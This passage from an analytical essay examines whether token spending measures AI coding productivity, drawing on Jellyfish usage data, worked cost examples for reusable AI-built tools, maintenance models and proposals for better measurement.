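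Meta took its leaderboard down in April, soon after the press reported on it. Amazon also dropped its tracking after employees set bots to useless tasks, according to *Cognition CEO says tech companies got ‘carried away’ with token leaderboards* (Rogelberg, 2026). Shopify kept its figures but renamed the leaderboard a "usage dashboard", and it now cuts off anyone whose spending suddenly jumps until they confirm it was intentional. As with pull requests, token counts became less informative once people had a reason to raise them.

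### Twice the pull requests, ten times the tokens for each

The main data linking tokens to output come from Jellyfish's *Is “tokenmaxxing” cost effective?* (2026), which covers 12,000 developers at 200 companies in the first quarter of 2026. The table compares the fifth of developers who spent the least on tokens with the fifth who spent the most. Its last row adds an engineer's cost of $15,000 a month, the figure used earlier for Uber's cap.

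| Over the quarter | Lowest fifth | Highest fifth |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens per developer, at list prices | $3 | $1,822 |
| Pull requests merged per developer | 11 | 23 |
| Token cost per pull request | $0.28 | $89.32 |
| Cost per pull request including the engineer | about $4,090 | about $2,040 |

Jellyfish concludes that very heavy use raises output but is not cost-effective. The last row suggests that it is cost-effective, because the engineer costs so much more than the tokens. But that holds only if the tokens caused the extra pull requests, and the data show only a correlation. Developers who were already productive have more work to hand to an agent, and He and colleagues found that early adopters were far ahead of their peers before they had AI.

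For about 7,500 of the developers, Jellyfish could match tokens to pull requests. The median developer used about 7 million tokens per pull request and the top tenth about 69 million. Jellyfish describes this as nearly ten times the tokens for twice the output, but the tenfold gap is per pull request, so someone who merges twice as many at that rate uses about twenty times the tokens in total. Jellyfish sells software that tracks engineers' output, so it benefits if managers decide that token counts are not enough. The pattern is still plausible, since token spending per pull request also rose more than tenfold at the company that He and colleagues studied.

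Some firms spend far more than anyone in the table. Shore's *Are You Getting Your Money's Worth from AI?* describes an organisation of 170 people that measured a 2.1-fold gain in productivity while its heaviest users each spent $21,000 a month on tokens. An engineer who costs $15,000 a month would cost 2.4 times as much with those tokens, so the average gain would not cover the extra cost. The heaviest users may have gained more than the average. Shore doesn't report how the organisation measured the gain.

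Token counts are a poor measure of effort as well as results. Nate Meyvis, quoted by Glassman, points out that total use grows roughly with the square of a session's length, because the model reprocesses the whole conversation at each exchange. If each exchange adds one unit of text, a session of 40 exchanges processes 820 units, while four sessions of 10 process 220. An engineer who clears the conversation between tasks can therefore do the same work with about a quarter of the tokens. The difference in cost is smaller, because providers charge less for text the model has already processed.

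### What this month's tokens leave out

Waste makes token counts overstate the gain from AI, but they arguably also understate it when AI is used to build lasting tools. Suppose an engineer spends an afternoon in January using an agent to write a script that prepares the data for a daily report. Those tokens count toward January's total. In June the script still runs every morning, but it uses no tokens because it is ordinary code, so June's count doesn't include the time it is still saving the engineer. The same applies to a test suite or data pipeline built with AI.

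Several people have published parts of this argument, but apparently nobody has presented it specifically as a reason why token counts understate the productivity multiplier. *Turning Inference into Capital Assets* comes closest. Its author, a developer named Phoenix, judges a session with an agent by what remains when it ends. One of Phoenix's products has AI describe each image once and saves the description for every later use. Phoenix also argues that the number of tokens spent can't show whether something like this was worth building.

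In *Return on Tokens (ROT)*, Wagner compares AI to a compiler, a program that translates a programmer's instructions into a form the computer can run repeatedly. Wagner argues that people should work out the rules of a job and have AI write them as code, which then does the job using almost no tokens. Wagner says this makes tokens more like an investment in equipment than a running cost. Wagner's company, Poetic, sells this approach, so its claim to use 100 times fewer tokens needs independent evidence.

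Every's *Compound engineering* applies a similar idea to whole projects, where each piece of work should make the next one easier. Free Press Journal's *You can never offload human learning* reports that Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella has written of companies building up "token capital" alongside their staff's knowledge.

Lasting tools can lower an engineer's token count while increasing the gain in output. Google Cloud advises developers to write scripts for repetitive chores and to save their instructions in reusable files instead of repeating them in every prompt. The agent still uses tokens to read those files, however. Suppose an instruction file is 5,000 tokens long and an engineer runs ten sessions a day of 20 exchanges each. Over 20 working days, the model processes the file 4,000 times, or 20 million tokens. Jellyfish's median developer used about 51 million tokens a month in total.

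### One tool, then ten

Suppose a tool takes 4 hours to build with AI and saves 15 minutes on each of 200 working days, or 50 hours. It needs 10 minutes of upkeep a week for 40 weeks, or 6.7 hours. The net saving in the first year is

50 − 4 − 6.7 = 39.3 hours.

Work that used to fill a 1,600-hour year now takes about 1,561 hours, a multiplier of 1,600 / 1,561, or 1.025. Ten such tools would save 393 hours, and the multiplier would be 1,600 / 1,207, or 1.33, if the tools sped up the extra work as much as they did the old. If the engineer instead spends the 393 hours on work the tools do not help with, the year yields work that would have taken 1,993 hours without them, and the multiplier is 1.25.

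The return on tokens depends heavily on the period measured. Wagner defines this return as the value of the output minus the cost of the tokens, divided by that cost. Suppose building the tool used $50 of tokens and the engineer's time is worth $112.50 an hour ($15,000 a month at 1,600 hours a year). In the first four weeks, the tool saves 5 hours and takes 4 hours and 40 minutes to build and maintain. The net gain of 20 minutes is worth $37.50, a return of −25%. Over the full year, the net gain is worth about $4,425, a return of roughly 8,750%.

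The AI judge that METR used on its staff's transcripts gives no credit for setting up agents but still counts the setup as time spent with AI. If an engineer spends 2 hours on an instruction file and 2 hours on work that would take 10 hours without AI, the time savings factor for the day is 2.5 instead of 5. Any benefit from the file appears only if later sessions go faster, and METR collected transcripts for a single month.

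The judge does credit an ordinary script, but only for the time it would take to write by hand, not for the time it later saves. If the tool in the example would take 20 hours to write by hand, the judge credits 20 hours whether the engineer uses it every day or never.

*One Developer Is All You Need* (Vilas Boas, Pinto and colleagues, 2026) describes a case similar to the example. A single engineer at a Brazilian bank used AI agents to build a digital signature service planned for a team of four. In the first three weeks, the engineer set up the project, wrote detailed specifications, and delivered 0.59 points of work per hour on the bank's scale of complexity. The agents later reused that material, and the rate rose to 2.79 and then 3.21.

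Measuring only the first three weeks would have missed most of the gain. But the bank's scale gives no points for some set-up work and more points for the kind of task that became common later, so part of the rise comes from the scoring. The average over all nine weeks, 2.20 points per hour, at least includes the time spent on preparation. The engineer was also one of the researchers, and nobody did the same work without the reused specifications for comparison.

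### How the savings can disappear

The example uses generous assumptions, and small changes to them affect the result. The next table shows the net hours AI saves per tool in the first year and the multiplier for ten tools, calculated the same way as the 1.33.

| Change to the example | Hours saved per tool | Multiplier, ten tools |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39 | 1.33 |
| Upkeep takes twice as long | 33 | 1.26 |
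| Engineer would have built the tools by hand, in 20 hours each | 16 | 1.13 |
| Engineer uses only three of the ten | 9 | 1.06 |
| A better model makes each tool obsolete after 60 working days | 9 | 1.06 |
| Nobody did the work before, and it has no value | −11 | 0.94 |

The third row matters because a tool that saves 43 hours a year after upkeep is worth building even if it takes 20 hours by hand. For an engineer who would have built it anyway, AI saves only 16 hours of building time. The full 39 hours count as a gain from AI only if the tool would not have been built without it. That may be common, since people under deadlines often put off work that would save more time within the year than it takes.

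Maintenance is the most familiar objection. In *You Need AI That Reduces Maintenance Costs*, Shore assumes that each month of writing code creates 10 days of maintenance in the following year and 5 days in every year after that. A team that starts from nothing would then spend more than half its time on maintenance after 31 months. If the team adopts AI after three years, and AI doubles both its output of code and the time needed to maintain each piece, its time for new work jumps, but falls back to its pre-AI level within five months and soon drops below where it would have been without AI. If the new code is as easy to maintain as the old, the gain lasts 19 months. Giving up AI does not help much, because the extra code still needs maintenance.

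Shore's numbers are illustrative, based on an imagined survey of 50 developers, and he says that the teams he advised were not quite as badly off as the model predicts. The model also assumes that people maintain code at their old speed. If AI halved maintenance time, a team could maintain twice as much code with the same effort. Shore accepts that this would also solve the problem, and Anthropic's 800 fixes to one type of error suggest that AI can speed up maintenance.

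Under Shore's assumptions, maintenance is less of a problem for a small tool than for a large product. Ten days of maintenance for a month of coding is about half the time it took to write the code. A tool that would take 20 hours to write by hand would need 10 hours of maintenance in the first year and 5 in each later year, not far from the 6.7 hours in the example. Maintenance would have to reach 69 minutes a week, about seven times what the example assumes, before the tool saved no time in its first year. Product features bring in customers, but they usually don't save the engineer any time to offset their maintenance.

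Justin Duke, who runs the newsletter company Buttondown, makes much the same distinction in *Just aim the cannon correctly* (Applied Cartography, 2026), a reply to Shore. Duke agrees that AI does harm when a team uses it only to add features, but reports large benefits from using it to remove everyday friction, such as slow tests and manual checks before merging. Duke suggests scoring the difficulty of each routine operation, with points for every ten seconds of waiting and every extra click, and working to lower the score. The evidence is one person's experience, and the scores don't convert into hours.

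Tools that nobody reuses are probably the most common source of waste. The tool in the example takes about 19 working days of use to save the time spent building it, so if someone uses it for only a week, it takes more time than it saves. Phoenix tries to avoid this by turning part of a project into a reusable component only when a second project needs it, or when it is already general enough to reuse. This means doing some work twice, but it prevents much of the waste.

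Some tools do work that was not worth doing. A dashboard that replaces 15 minutes of checking figures each day saves no time if nobody used to check them, and its only value is then in the figures themselves. Such a dashboard is like a Cadillac task repeated every morning. Vanlightly thinks the danger is greatest in large organisations, where most workers are far from the customer and may not notice that their work adds little.

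Better models can also make a working tool worthless. Phoenix spent £700 on video analysis with a custom set of tools, and a week later a new model, Opus 5.5, outperformed them. *What Actually Compounds in AI Coding* (2026) argues that clever prompts last only until the next model or two, while tests, project documentation and written standards keep their value. This seems generally right, because a test describes what the software should do, whichever model writes the code. But many instruction files mix lasting standards with workarounds for a particular model, and someone has to remove the workarounds when they stop being useful.

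The same article warns that poor work accumulates too. An agent may copy badly written code it finds in a project, mistaking it for the house style. In one experiment the article describes, critical security flaws rose by 37.6% after AI revised code samples for five rounds. A token count includes both the tokens that produced the bad code and those later used to repair it, so the total rises twice for work that left the project no better off.

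### What data would settle it

Companies could test the argument fairly easily by having each tool log every run, which would let them see who used it and when they stopped. The logs would have to include abandoned tools, because an average over the tools still in use would leave out most of the failures. Phoenix suggests tracking repair time and accepted results alongside reuse, and companies could also record the tokens used to build each tool.

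The time a job takes without the tool is harder to measure, but a company could switch the tool off on randomly chosen days and time the job when it is done by hand. In the example, the company would lose 5 hours of savings over 20 days without the tool. If the time by hand varied by about 10 minutes from day to day, the 20-day average would typically be within about 2 minutes of the true average. This method works for daily chores but would reveal little about a test suite whose main benefit is to prevent one serious failure a year.

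A log also can't show whether the engineer would have built the tool without AI. The best time to ask is before the work starts, when the engineer can still judge how long the tool would take to build by hand and whether it would be worth building that way.
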